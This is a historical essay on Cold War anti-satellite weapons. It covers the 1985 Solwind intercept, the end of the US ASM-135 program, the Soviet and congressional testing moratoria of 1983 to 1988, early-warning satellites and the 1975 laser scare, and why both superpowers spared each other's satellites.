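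The homing vehicle struck Solwind at a height of 555 km. Pearson adds the missile's speed to the satellite's to get a closing speed of 36,000 feet (11 km) a second, which would be correct for a head-on collision. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Vought ASM-135A Anti-Satellite Missile* gives 15,000 miles an hour, or 6.7 km a second. But a satellite at that height travels at about 7.6 km a second, so that figure would be right only if the missile had been moving partly in the same direction. Parsch treats the same number as a minimum, which is more plausible.

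The collision produced 285 pieces of debris, according to Smithsonian magazine, and the last of them took almost 19 years to fall back into the atmosphere. The team knew the debris would spread and stay in orbit for years, but people worried less about that then.

An Air Force officer had announced that Solwind had "outlived its usefulness". A week later it emerged that the satellite had been sending scientific data until the moment of impact. In November 1985 *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported that solar scientists had lost one of the satellite's most important instruments, a coronagraph, which blocks the Sun's bright disc to show the faint gas around it. They had used it to follow clouds of material that the Sun throws out every 20 to 40 hours on average.

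Another satellite, Solar Max, could observe these clouds from about 1.6 to six solar radii from the Sun's center. Solwind covered the region from three to ten, so together they could follow a cloud much farther than either could alone. They had operated together for only a few months in 1980 before Solar Max broke down, and then again from April 1984, after astronauts repaired it. Robert MacQueen, who directed a leading solar observatory, warned that if Solar Max failed again, scientists would be "completely blind" to the outer part of the Sun's atmosphere.

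The Air Force replied that Solwind had lasted far longer than its planned three years, that Solar Max was working well, and that nobody seemed to have processed the last three years of data. But the scientists had little chance to make their case. The Naval Research Laboratory, which operated the coronagraph, did not know the satellite was in danger when it recommended keeping it. When the Air Force gave notice that it would end the mission, it classified the satellite's name, so the laboratory could not ask outside experts for support.

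A working satellite also had an advantage as a target. An Air Force spokesman said the team needed the satellite's radio signals to know whether the missile had succeeded.

The test proved that the missile could hit a satellite, but it was the only attempt, and the conditions were favorable. The Air Force had planned the date in advance and was attacking one of its own satellites, which did not try to escape or release decoys. The Air Force launched the missile twice more in 1986, but Congress had by then prohibited tests against objects in space, so both launches were aimed at stars and tested the sensor but not the final collision. Planners adjusted the calculations so that the weapon would treat each star as an object orbiting the Earth.

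### Why the program ended

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci cancelled the missile in February 1988 and blamed testing restrictions. According to an Air Force-sponsored study quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the causes were homing guidance problems and testing delays, both of which had raised the cost. The Space Review's *Blunt arrows* (2005) attributes the cancellation to "spiraling costs and limited capabilities".

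The program's estimated cost rose from $500 million to $3.6 billion by January 1983, and GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program Needs a Fresh Look* (1983) questioned whether the Air Force was developing the right weapon. Congress began to limit testing later that year. The estimate reached $4.1 billion in 1985 and more than $5 billion by 1986. About two-thirds of the increase came before the first restrictions, although the original figure may have covered a smaller program.

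Congress caused some of the later delay. It withheld money for early production until Reagan reported on his plans for arms control, which delayed some contract awards from January to June 1984. Air Force officials said this was partly why the missile's planned entry into service slipped by a year. But the contractor's production estimates were also higher than expected, and the restrictions were at most part of the reason for that.

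The December 1985 ban on tests against targets did more damage. In *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986), GAO agreed with an Air Force official that these tests were vital at that stage of development. The Air Force was spending about $10 million a month on the program's contracts while it could not carry them out. The ban also made it harder to show that engineers had solved the guidance problems.

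Congress separately cut funding for missile production in the 1986 budget and refused it altogether for the next two years, so the Air Force would have lacked the money to build the planned force even if the tests had gone well. The Defense Department had not approved production either, and about $100 million of earlier production money remained uncommitted in mid-1986.

There is less evidence about the Air Force's priorities. In May 1985, four months before the Solwind test, the service's under secretary ordered a review of whether the weapon still suited the threat and how to improve it. The Pentagon scaled the program back in 1987. These decisions suggest doubts about the missile but do not show that the Air Force wanted to abandon it. Hunter notes that the administration gave all three services a share in the successor program, possibly because the Navy's indifference had hurt this one.

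Parsch gives another political reason, that the missile might have violated treaties on the military use of space. This is unlikely to have been decisive, because no treaty prohibited non-nuclear weapons against satellites. More probably, rising costs and technical trouble had left the program with few supporters, and the restrictions on testing then removed its best chance of gaining more. The program might have survived if the missile had been cheaper, or if tests had continued and it had kept hitting targets.

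The Pentagon still wanted to be able to destroy Soviet satellites after the cancellation. Carlucci later called the lack of an American ASAT the "single most vulnerable point in the country's defense", and work on a replacement soon began. A retired Air Force official told The Space Review that the service had secretly kept the F-15 weapon usable for a year after the public cancellation. If so, GAO's count of missiles and parts in 1986 implies that it had no more than nine complete interceptors left after the last test. That would have been almost enough for the six to ten satellites Ford had wanted to be able to destroy in a week.

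## The Soviet pledge of 1983 and the congressional moratorium of 1985

The Soviet Union last tested its interceptor against a target in June 1982, and in August 1983 it announced a conditional halt to further launches. From December 1985, American law barred tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet halt lasted. The two governments signed no agreement to stop testing, and the Reagan administration tried for most of the next two years to have the American ban lifted.

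### The draft treaties of 1981 and 1983

In August 1981 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the United Nations a draft treaty against putting "weapons of any kind" into orbit. The ban expressly covered reusable spacecraft with crews, which meant the Space Shuttle. Each country would also promise not to destroy, damage, disturb or change the course of another's spacecraft, unless that spacecraft carried weapons. This exception was narrower than the one for "hostile acts" that the Soviet side had wanted in 1979. But another article required satellites to operate in "strict accordance with international law", and *ASAT Arms Control* connects this to the old Soviet complaint about foreign television broadcasts from space.

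The draft did not cover weapons based on the ground or carried by aircraft, so *ASAT Arms Control* concludes that both countries could have kept their interceptors. This is less certain for the Soviet interceptor, which had to carry its explosive into orbit to attack. Taken literally, the draft would have stopped Soviet tests and allowed American ones, but Soviet diplomats presumably had in mind weapons that stayed in orbit.

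Gromyko's second draft, in the UN General Assembly's *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Use of Force* (1983), went much further. Countries would promise not to test or create new anti-satellite systems and to destroy any they already had, so the Soviet Union was offering to scrap the only anti-satellite interceptor then in service. Each country would use its national technical means to check compliance, and a committee would meet within a month if any member asked. The treaty would have no time limit and would take effect once five countries, including both superpowers, had ratified it.

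The new draft also had no special exception for hostile acts. It preserved countries' rights under the UN Charter, which include self-defense. Vance had been willing to mention self-defense in 1979, so the two sides could probably have settled one of the main disputes of the earlier talks, but the United States refused to negotiate on either draft.

Some of the American objections were reasonable. The 1983 draft prohibited any military use of crewed spacecraft, but the United States planned to launch its military and intelligence satellites, including those that monitored arms treaties, from the Shuttle. The draft also did not define an anti-satellite system. It was unclear, for example, whether the Soviet Union would have to give up Galosh, a nuclear-armed missile interceptor that might also have been able to attack satellites.

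*ASAT Arms Control* gives two possible motives for the Soviet proposals. Moscow may have wanted propaganda, since it could blame the United States for refusing to talk, or to restrict a technology in which the Americans were likely to do better. Podvig (2013), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, stresses Reagan's missile defense plan of March 1983, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders saw it as part of a coordinated American effort to change the strategic balance. Because the defense would rely heavily on equipment in space, they used the debate about it to press for limits on space weapons. SDI helps to explain why the second draft was so much broader, but it can't explain the first, which came 19 months before Reagan's speech.

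### Andropov's pledge

Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced the halt in testing to nine visiting American senators in the Kremlin on 18 August 1983. The Soviet diplomat Issraelyan (1983) circulated an official text to the Committee on Disarmament, an international negotiating body, in *Letter Dated 25 August 1983*. The Soviet Union promised not to be "the first to put into outer space" an anti-satellite weapon of any kind. It imposed "a unilateral moratorium on such launchings" for as long as other countries, including the United States, refrained from "stationing" such weapons in space.

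The promise not to be "first" was odd, since the Soviet Union had already sent 20 interceptors into orbit to attack targets. NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed* took the promise to mean *new* anti-satellite weapons. Only the moratorium on launches had practical effect. It had no end date, and it did not restrict research, production, or interceptors kept ready on the ground. In principle, any country, not only the United States, could have released Moscow from it.

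The condition was also badly matched to the American missile, which flew up to its target and never stayed in orbit. Under a strict reading of "stationing", the United States could have tested it indefinitely without giving the Soviet Union grounds to resume testing. The senators' translation uses "placing in space", which is not much clearer.

Western military experts told Reuter that the pledge seemed timed for the first American test, which they expected within weeks but which took place five months later. Eight of the senators were also suspicious. In *Dangerous Stalemate* (Pell, Long and colleagues, 1983), they pointed out that the Soviet weapon was already operational and might need few further tests, so the moratorium did little to constrain Moscow and could turn public opinion against American tests.

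The senators took the draft treaty more seriously. They asked Andropov three times whether he would accept the measures needed to verify it, and he eventually answered "Of course!" without giving details. They thought it would be hard to confirm that the Soviets had eliminated their interceptor, because its rocket had other uses, and hard to find small missiles designed to be launched from aircraft. They still urged the administration to reopen talks quickly, even though a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board just as the senators returned home.

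### The administration's case against a ban

Congress had made some of the missile's funding depend on a report about arms control in space, and Reagan submitted it on 31 March 1984. In his covering letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), he wrote that a ban would be very difficult to verify, that satellites faced threats from "diverse sources", and that Soviet satellites used for targeting "undermine conventional and nuclear deterrence". He had found no further agreement that would serve the United States and its allies, and thought formal negotiations would be unproductive until these problems were solved.

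The difficulty of verification depended on what an agreement prohibited. That June, Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, said tracking stations and electronic eavesdropping could detect violations, with consultations in doubtful cases, according to the news report *U.S. cool on move to ban space weapons*. His claim was plausible for tests in orbit but much less so for weapons in storage.

The "diverse sources" of danger were real too. *Violating SALT*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, listed Galosh and ground-based lasers as well as the interceptor, and accused Moscow of electronically interfering with American satellites that monitored Soviet missile tests. A ban on interceptors would not have removed the other threats. But this was mainly a reason not to rely on a ban for protection, because satellites would still have faced fewer dangers with one.

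The argument about targeting satellites was more fundamental, because better verification could not answer it. To destroy Soviet ocean-surveillance satellites in a war, the United States would need an anti-satellite weapon even if the Soviet Union gave up its own.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Space Weapons Race* (1983), had argued for stopping tests immediately. It said that neither side could yet threaten the other's vital satellites, and that limits on more advanced weapons would be harder to verify. The first claim was true of early-warning satellites in high orbits but not of American photographic satellites, which the Soviet interceptor could reach.

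In June 1984 Moscow proposed talks in Vienna that September, with both sides halting testing and deployment from the opening day. The Reagan administration agreed to discuss limits on anti-satellite weapons but also wanted to discuss how to resume negotiations on nuclear missiles, and it would not commit to a halt in advance. The Soviet government said this made the talks "impossible". In the view of *Physics Today*, both sides were trying to keep negotiations possible without committing themselves before the American election. New talks on nuclear and space weapons began in Geneva in March 1985 but soon stalled over SDI.

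### From certification to prohibition

Congress restricted tests by refusing to pay for them. The first resolutions, in 1981 and 1982, only asked the president to negotiate, and none passed. Larry Pressler, a Republican senator, was one of the earliest sponsors, but George Brown, a Democratic representative from California, was the most persistent.

The table lists Brown's proposals and the resulting law. A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year. The vote counts come from the Los Angeles Times and the roll-call database Voteview, including its pages *99th Congress > House > Vote 748* and *100th Congress > House > Vote 562*.

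| Fiscal year | Brown's proposal in the House | Law on tests against objects in space |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | No money to buy the missile (defeated) | Tests allowed if the president certified two conditions |
| 1985 | No tests unless the Soviet Union or another foreign power tested first (passed) | Up to three tests, after a certification with four conditions and 15 days' notice |
| 1986 | No tests unless the Soviet Union resumed (passed, 229–193) | Brown's ban, from December 1985 |
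| 1987 | Renewal (passed, 222–197) | Ban renewed |
| 1988 | Renewal (passed, 229–188) | Ban renewed for one year |
| 1989 | Ban with no time limit (defeated, 197–205) | Ban lapsed |

Senator Paul Tsongas, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote the first restriction, and the Senate passed it unanimously in 1983. It required the president to certify that he was trying in good faith to negotiate a comprehensive ban and that tests were necessary for national security in the meantime. The restriction did not apply to lasers and other beam weapons.

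In 1984 the House voted for Brown's ban, but the Senate preferred a compromise by Tsongas and John Warner, a Republican. It reduced the goal of negotiations to the "strictest possible limitations" consistent with national security. It also required the president to certify that tests were needed to avoid "clear and irrevocable harm to the national security", would not seriously damage the prospects for an agreement, and complied with the ABM Treaty. Congress allowed no tests against objects in space before 1 March 1985.

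These conditions left the decision to Reagan, who made the certification on 20 August 1985. He said that he was negotiating in good faith, but he also called a comprehensive ban unverifiable and contrary to American interests. He argued that tests could give the Soviet Union an "incentive" to reach agreements (Reagan Library 1985).

Brown and three other Democratic representatives joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in a lawsuit arguing that this certification did not meet the law's requirements. The judge refused to stop the test. According to AIP's *Physics Today*, she considered the matter mainly a political question, thought the plaintiffs lacked legal standing, and saw little evidence that the test would do "irreparable harm". The missile destroyed Solwind the next day. One of Brown's aides concluded that only an outright ban would work.

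An outright ban had seemed unlikely. In May the Senate had voted 50 to 35 against a moratorium proposed by John Kerry, as Voteview records, and most observers expected no tighter limits if Reagan appeared serious about arms control at his November summit with Gorbachev. But the House had approved Brown's ban again in June, and Congress included it in *Public Law 99-190* (1985), a spending measure dated 19 December. The Los Angeles Times' *President Signs $368-Billion Funding Bill* reported that the military could not test anti-satellite weapons unless Reagan could prove the Soviet Union had resumed its own tests. Peace Magazine called the ban a "surprise Christmas present" and the first significant limit on both superpowers' weapons since SALT II.

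### The arguments in Congress

The June debate was largely about whether American tests would make Soviet restraint more or less likely. Les AuCoin, a Democrat, pointed out that the Soviets had not tested while the United States held off testing against objects in space, and called this "tacit arms control". His colleague Norman Dicks predicted that if the United States went ahead, "the Soviets are going to do the same thing". Both remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House* (1985).

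Republicans replied that the Soviet Union would have no reason to sign a treaty if Congress gave it what it wanted for nothing. Ken Kramer compared this to giving up all one's marbles before the game. He also said Moscow had a "total and complete monopoly" on these weapons. AuCoin answered that the Soviet interceptor was "out of the Stone Age" and had failed every test of its heat-seeking sensor.

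Contrary to Dicks's prediction, the Soviet Union did not resume testing after the United States destroyed Solwind. The Republicans had hoped to use the missile as leverage, but the United States got no agreement on anti-satellite weapons at Geneva even after testing it successfully.

### Renewal and expiry

The first ban ran until 30 September 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. That spring, Brown and Les Aspin, another Democratic representative, had publicly opposed continuing the missile program at all. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House said that Congress was undermining its negotiators and had caused many of the program's problems by prohibiting tests. It argued that American satellites would be safe only if an adversary knew it could not destroy them "with impunity".

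Congress renewed the ban that November in *Public Law 99-661* (1986). The following May, Reagan published a paper asking for relief from the moratorium (American Presidency Project, 1987). He could have ended the ban without a vote by certifying that the Soviet Union had tested an anti-satellite weapon, but he did not. Since he badly wanted the ban lifted, this is good evidence that American intelligence had not detected a Soviet test.

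In November 1987, the administration finally accepted the moratorium for one year as part of a broader bargain over defense spending. In return, Congress dropped its demand for a ban on nuclear tests above one kiloton, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*. The resulting section of *Public Law 100-180* (1987) is titled "One-year United States moratorium on testing antisatellite weapons".

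The Pentagon had already cancelled the missile when the House rejected an indefinite test ban in April 1988 and the moratorium lapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* noted the irony that the administration, discouraged by the earlier bans, had already given up its plans for such tests.

### Was it reciprocity?

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1982, before Congress had restricted American tests and before the American missile had flown, so it was not responding to American restraint. Soviet leaders may not have decided to stop before 1983. When Andropov made his pledge, 14 months had passed since the last Soviet test, slightly less than the 15 months between that test and the one before it.

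The pledge looks more like a response to American plans. In his 1981 memorandum, now at the Reagan Library, Stearman wrote that the Soviets typically sought arms control when they saw the United States "forging ahead" in some area of defense. The August 1983 announcement fits this pattern, since an American test was approaching and SDI was five months old. American activity may therefore have contributed to the Soviet halt by giving Moscow programs it wanted to stop.

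The Soviet Union also did not retaliate as strict reciprocity would have required. Its officials kept changing the conditions for ending the moratorium. Andropov implied that it would end when American testing began, and Chernenko said in June 1984 that "new tests" would end it. In May 1985 General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff said it would end if the United States *completed* its tests of the missile. That September the official news agency, Tass, warned that a test against a target in space would leave the Soviet Union "free" of its commitment. The United States launched the missile five times between January 1984 and the end of 1986, once against a satellite, and the Soviet halt continued after each launch.

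Tass had claimed only a right to resume testing, and Moscow had good reasons not to use it. A Soviet test in the autumn of 1985 would have soured relations before the summit and probably defeated Brown's ban in Congress. After December, it would have allowed the United States to resume testing its missile against targets. The congressional moratorium gave Soviet leaders a specific reason to continue a halt they had begun for other reasons. When General Zavalishin urged Gorbachev to resume tests in May 1987, the House was renewing the ban and Reagan was asking Congress to end it. A Soviet test would have settled that dispute in Reagan's favor. Gorbachev refused, but Zavalishin's account does not give his reason, so it is only an inference that the moratorium influenced him.

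The American law made restraint explicitly conditional on Soviet behavior, but Congress imposed it on an unwilling president. Moscow may have found this restraint more credible than a promise from Reagan, because he could not end it alone without evidence of a Soviet test. It was still less secure than a treaty, since one lost vote in the House could stop its renewal.

The United States gave up more by halting tests than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union kept a weapon it had tested 20 times and could still launch in a war. It mainly gave up the chance to prove its unreliable optical sensor and to check that its interceptors still worked. The United States had hit one satellite and needed more tests before it could rely on its missile. Congress could accept this imbalance partly because many members thought the Soviet weapon was poor and the American one too expensive.

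Both countries could continue research, and the United States could still test its missile by aiming it at stars. The halts slowed the development of weapons, especially the American missile, but neither side promised not to attack satellites with the weapons it already had.

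## Early-warning satellites and the laser scare of 1975

Neither side's interceptor could reach the altitudes where early-warning satellites spent most or all of their time. But a laser beam can reach geostationary orbit in about a tenth of a second, and in late 1975 many in the US Defense Department suspected that a Soviet beam had done so.

### How the satellites detected missiles

The American satellites belonged to the Defense Support Program (DSP). The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)* explains that the Air Force chose geostationary orbit partly because it required fewer satellites. Watching the Soviet Union might have taken 20 or more satellites in low orbit, or nine or ten in elongated elliptical orbits. Two could do it from geostationary orbit, but they needed much more sensitive sensors. The Air Force later settled on three. One over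 the Indian Ocean watched Soviet and Chinese missile fields, and the other two watched for missiles launched from submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific.

Each satellite carried an infrared telescope tilted 7.5 degrees from the satellite's spin axis. The satellite turned once every ten seconds, and each turn swept a line of about 2,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth. One sweep could not distinguish a missile from a forest fire or from sunlight on the edge of a cloud. *U.S. Moves to Upgrade Missile Warning* (Miller, 1974) explained that the system therefore waited for several detections in a row. Unlike a fire, a missile moved, and its movement showed roughly where it was going. The satellites usually spotted a Soviet launch within 90 seconds. They lost the missile when its engine burned out, and radars had to find it again.

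The Soviet Union used highly elliptical 12-hour orbits because its northern location made geostationary satellites harder to operate. Satellites move more slowly at high altitude, so each one spent about nine hours of every orbit above 20,000 km, over the northern hemisphere, and then passed quickly through its low point in the south. Several satellites had to take turns to keep a constant watch.

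### What their loss would have meant

Without satellites, each side would have had to rely on radar, which cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. An empty radar screen would therefore not have ruled out an attack during the first 10 to 15 minutes after a supposed launch.

In November 1979 a computer at the American warning center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), officials discovered the error only when they looked at the raw satellite data and found no launches. The article credits this check with averting nuclear war. That is hard to prove, since the radars would eventually have found nothing either. Without the satellite data, though, officials would have had to wait for the radars while warheads seemed to be on the way.

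The satellites could also raise false alarms. *Space-Based Early Warning* (Richelson, 2013) describes a new satellite over the Atlantic that reported nonexistent launches on 5 and 13 April 1981, in the two weeks after a gunman wounded President Reagan. The Air Force's Aerospace Defense Command warned that the later reports "could have resulted in unacceptable posturing" of American nuclear forces. Using satellites and radars together was safer because each provided a check on the other's errors.

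The American satellites also carried sensors to locate nuclear explosions. This made them less clearly defensive, because American commanders could have used the sensors to learn which targets they had hit. Fetter thought this ability might make satellites tempting to attack in a nuclear war.

### Orbits and reach

A National Reconnaissance Office study of October 1976, described in The Space Review's *Battle for the heavens*, put the Soviet interceptor's reach at 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 km). The table compares the main figures for both sides' weapons with the altitudes of the satellites they would have had to hit.

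| Weapon and estimate | Maximum reach (km) | Height of the other side's early-warning satellites (km) | Shortfall (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet interceptor, shown in tests according to the CIA | 1,600 | 36,000 | 34,400 |
| Soviet interceptor, National Reconnaissance Office | 4,600 | 36,000 | 31,400 |
| Soviet interceptor, Office of Technology Assessment | 5,000 | 36,000 | 31,000 |
| American missile, usual figure | 560 | 760 to 40,000 | 200 at the low point |
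| American missile, Parsch's higher figure | 1,000 | 760 to 40,000 | None for about ten minutes per orbit |

Both American agencies thought a larger rocket might carry the Soviet interceptor to geostationary orbit, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet Union had never tested the combination. In April 1976 Scowcroft told Ford there was no evidence yet of a Soviet capability against satellites in high orbits.

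A missile attack at that height would also have been slow. Fetter estimated that a fast missile would take at least an hour, and the path that uses the least energy takes more than five. The warning satellites themselves would have detected the large rocket needed. The defender would then have had time to work out the rocket's purpose and put nuclear forces on alert, so the attacker would have lost much of the surprise the attack was meant to protect.

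The Soviet satellites were closer to being in range, because their low point was only 200 km above the American missile's usual ceiling. If the missile could reach 1,000 km, each satellite would have been within range for about ten minutes in every 12 hours. But it would have been over the southern hemisphere at the time, far from the planned F-15 bases in Virginia and Washington state. The Air Force would have needed an airfield or tanker aircraft there, as well as precise tracking. At its low point the satellite would have been moving at about 9.8 km a second, compared with 7.6 for Solwind, so the homing vehicle would have had less time to correct its aim. Disabling the whole network would have meant attacking up to nine satellites, and the first loss would have alerted Moscow.

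Fetter still considered satellites in these elliptical orbits much more vulnerable than geostationary ones, and in the long run he was probably right. A somewhat better American missile would have reached them, while the Soviet Union needed a much larger rocket to reach geostationary orbit.

### The infrared signals of 1975

On 18 October 1975, the satellite over the Indian Ocean detected an intense infrared source in the western Soviet Union. Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004) quotes a December 1975 Aviation Week report that described the source as 10 to 1,000 times as intense as a missile launch, a forest fire or a volcano. Richelson counted five such events in October and November, one lasting more than four hours. On 17 and 18 November, two other Air Force satellites, in long elliptical orbits, had similar trouble over the Soviet Union when the light affected their horizon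 sensors, which help a spacecraft stay correctly pointed.

At first, many in the Defense Department thought the Soviet Union was experimenting with lasers. The idea was reasonable, because a telescope that concentrates faint light on small detectors will also concentrate a laser beam on them. The Air Force had been expecting something like this. A year earlier, Miller had reported that it was developing a device for the inside of the telescope that would either warn of laser light or close a shutter against it. The satellite over the Indian Ocean had been in orbit since 1971, too early to carry the device.

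The satellite's usual check for false alarms could not distinguish a fire from a laser on the ground either, because it only separated moving missiles from stationary heat sources. Each detector also measured only a narrow band of infrared, which would have made it difficult to tell a laser's single wavelength from a flame's broad range of wavelengths.

The suspicion became public at an awkward time for arms control. On 8 December Aviation Week (1975) ran its laser story in a special report on the SALT debate, alongside a claim by Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was concealing Soviet violations. The warning satellites also collected information on Soviet missile tests, so deliberately blinding one might have broken the non-interference promise of 1972.

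Donald Rumsfeld, the new secretary of defense, played down the laser theory at his first meeting with the press. Soon afterwards the Pentagon released background material attributing the signals to breaks in Soviet gas pipelines. Aviation Week reported this on 5 January 1976, 11 weeks after the first event.

### What remains uncertain

Accounts differ on how firm the official conclusion was. Richelson writes that officials judged pipeline fires the most likely source. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)* says only that the Pentagon thought massive gas fires might have blinded the satellites. By May 1984 the fire was "widely believed" to be the cause, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*.

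Press accounts also differ on what happened to the satellite. The Christian Science Monitor described a sudden flash, after which the sensors blacked out. Aviation Week reported strong radiation but no known permanent damage.

Pipeline fires fit the Indian Ocean satellite's readings well, since burning gas explains radiation lasting more than four hours more easily than a weapon test does. It is less clear that fires also explain the trouble with the horizon sensors, which were different instruments in different orbits. This leaves some doubt, but it is not positive evidence of a laser. Similar blindings occurred later, including one reported in late 1982, and officials blamed reflected sunlight.

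The Air Force modified later sensors to resist lasers anyway. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the satellite protection policy that Ford approved in 1976 listed "possible laser attacks" among the threats. That October, the National Reconnaissance Office described a Soviet ground-based laser weapon as "probable". Two types of American photographic satellite had simple sensors to verify a laser attack, and the office planned better ones to "reduce ambiguities" about the cause of a failure.

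### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Six days after Aviation Week published its laser story, the Air Force launched another warning satellite. Within four days it was spinning out of control. The Space Review attributes the loss to a faulty heater, which let fuel freeze and thaw repeatedly until a valve ruptured. The leak set the satellite tumbling, and it seems to have later hit an unknown object, which made it spin faster.

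In a crisis, officials who had just read about Soviet lasers could easily have taken this for an attack. In 1975 they had time to investigate, and other satellites and radars were still working. With nuclear forces on alert, they might have had only minutes to choose between explanations that had taken weeks to sort out in peacetime. They could also have dismissed a real attack as a technical fault. After the Cold War, the Pentagon was still experimenting in space with ways to detect laser attacks, as Laser Focus World's *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites* reported.

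### The accidents agreement of 1971

The two governments had already agreed on a way to talk about such incidents. During the SALT negotiations, they set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hot line between Washington and Moscow. The first group's work led to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), which took effect when they signed it on 30 September 1971.

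Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". Urgent messages are to go mainly over the hot line. The article's wording covers satellites, radars and the links that carry their data, although it does not mention satellites specifically. The agreement has no end date.

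It offered only limited protection:

- It did not prohibit interference with warning systems.
- The duty to notify applied only if an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and each government had to judge that for itself.
- The other side did not have to explain what had happened. In unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 allowed a government to ask for information but did not require an answer.

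Sending a notice could also reveal to a rival that the sender's warning system was no longer working. A government that feared an imminent attack would have had good reason to hesitate. None of the accounts of the 1975 events mentions an American notice under Article 3. The United States may not have owed one, since nobody seems to have thought the signals might lead to war.

The agreement would have been most useful when the cause was an accident. If Moscow could quickly identify a burning pipeline and American satellites could photograph it, the suspicion might have ended within days. But a Soviet denial alone would have proved little, because a government that had used a laser would have denied it too.

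### The Shuttle story and the American lasers

According to a story that circulated after the Cold War, a Soviet laser at the Sary Shagan test range illuminated the Space Shuttle *Challenger* on 10 October 1984, disrupting its equipment and briefly blinding the crew. Members of the crew have denied it. The Reagan administration's conduct also makes it doubtful, since a laser attack on American astronauts would have been a powerful argument for the anti-satellite tests that Reagan had to justify to Congress in August 1985. Soviet engineers may have used a weak beam to track the Shuttle, but that would have been much less serious.

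There is better evidence that the United States aimed lasers at Soviet satellites. The 1991 Los Angeles Times article *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* reported that American stations in Hawaii were bouncing laser beams off Soviet spy satellites that tried to watch missile launches from California. Some critics said the lasers were deliberately used to blind the satellites temporarily, while other scientists and officials said they only measured distance and gathered intelligence. *Space Policy for Laser Imaging of Foreign Spacecraft* (Idell, 1992) stated that Defense Department policy prohibited illuminating any spacecraft with a laser without its owner's explicit permission.

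## Why both sides left these satellites alone

Early-warning satellites survived the Cold War in orbits that neither side had shown its interceptor could reach. American photographic satellites also survived, although they were within easy range of a Soviet interceptor that was ready to launch. The two cases may need different explanations, and some possible explanations do not involve tacit restraint. For example, a government that avoids nuclear explosions in space to save its own satellites would do so whatever its rival did.

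The table lists the main explanations and what one would expect if each were right.

| Explanation | Early-warning satellites | Reconnaissance satellites |
|---|---|---|
| An attack might look like the start of a nuclear war | The last satellites anyone would attack | Safer than satellites with no nuclear role |
| Both sides gained from watching each other | Safe in peacetime | Safe in peacetime, especially while treaties depended on them |
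| The victim would retaliate | Safe while the victim could hit back | Safe while the victim could hit back |
| The attacker would damage its own satellites | Safe from nuclear explosions, but not from lasers or jamming | Safe from nuclear explosions, and perhaps from weapons that leave debris |
| The weapons could not reach them | Safe from interceptors | Exposed in low orbit |
| Money and domestic politics held the weapons back | Few weapons to threaten them | Few weapons to threaten them |
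| The two sides never fought a direct war | Safe until a war | Safe until a war |

### The risk of starting a nuclear war

Krepon and Clary thought satellites would be "lucrative targets" in a superpower war because commanders relied on them for intelligence, orders and warning. They also thought attacks on satellites would make escalation extremely hard to control. The danger was greatest with early-warning satellites. A government that suddenly lost them would have to consider that its rival had blinded it to hide a missile attack, and it might launch its own missiles first. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, an essay from CISSM, a University of Maryland research center, similarly argues that in modern space warfare a country might in theory attack satellites without raising the risk of nuclear war, but that this is almost certainly impossible in practice.

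If this fear mattered, both sides should have planned to spare early-warning satellites even after they had begun attacking others. In December 1985, American intelligence analysts judged that during a conventional war the Soviet Union would probably not destroy satellites that gave warning of missile launches or specifically supported American nuclear forces, unless nuclear war seemed imminent. They thought it might interfere with such satellites in subtler ways, but could not say how likely that was. Smith had assumed in 1976 that the United States would not attack Soviet early-warning satellites "indiscriminately", which did not rule out a deliberate attack.

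In 1966, the United States vetoed a plan to photograph a Soviet satellite from a passing missile because of the risk of a misunderstanding. This is the best evidence that such concerns led either side to leave reconnaissance satellites alone. No comparable Soviet decision is known.

This fear would have weakened once leaders believed nuclear war was coming anyway, and they would have had more to gain by blinding the enemy. The 1985 analysts expected the Soviet Union to attack every American space system at that point, by every available means. The Soviet exercise of June 1982, which included launches of both an interceptor and nuclear missiles, fits that expectation.

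### The benefits of being watched

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the best-known account of shared benefit in *The Long Peace* (1987), which describes a "reconnaissance satellite regime" that helped keep relations between the superpowers stable. According to E-International Relations' summary of his argument, each side tacitly allowed the other to inspect it from above, so each could assess the other's strength to a "totally unprecedented" degree. A government that can count its rival's missiles has less reason to assume the worst, and it can sign a treaty without trusting the other side's figures.

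Aaron Bateman, a historian and former Air Force intelligence officer, calls this relationship "mutually assured surveillance", a play on "mutually assured destruction". In the abstract for a University of Oslo lecture, *Mutually Assured Surveillance at Risk*, he writes that satellites had become a primary source of transparency and stability by the early 1970s. Yet by the end of the decade both countries were developing weapons that could destroy them. Brookings' *Neither Star Wars nor Sanctuary* (2016) also describes satellites' role during much of the Cold War as "rather benign", because their most important use was to preserve strategic stability.

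The timing of Soviet diplomacy supports this explanation. Moscow began flying its own photographic satellites shortly before it dropped its demand for a ban on them in 1963. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, states that by 1962 both countries had such satellites and neither significantly protested against the other's, which dates the end of Soviet protests slightly too early.
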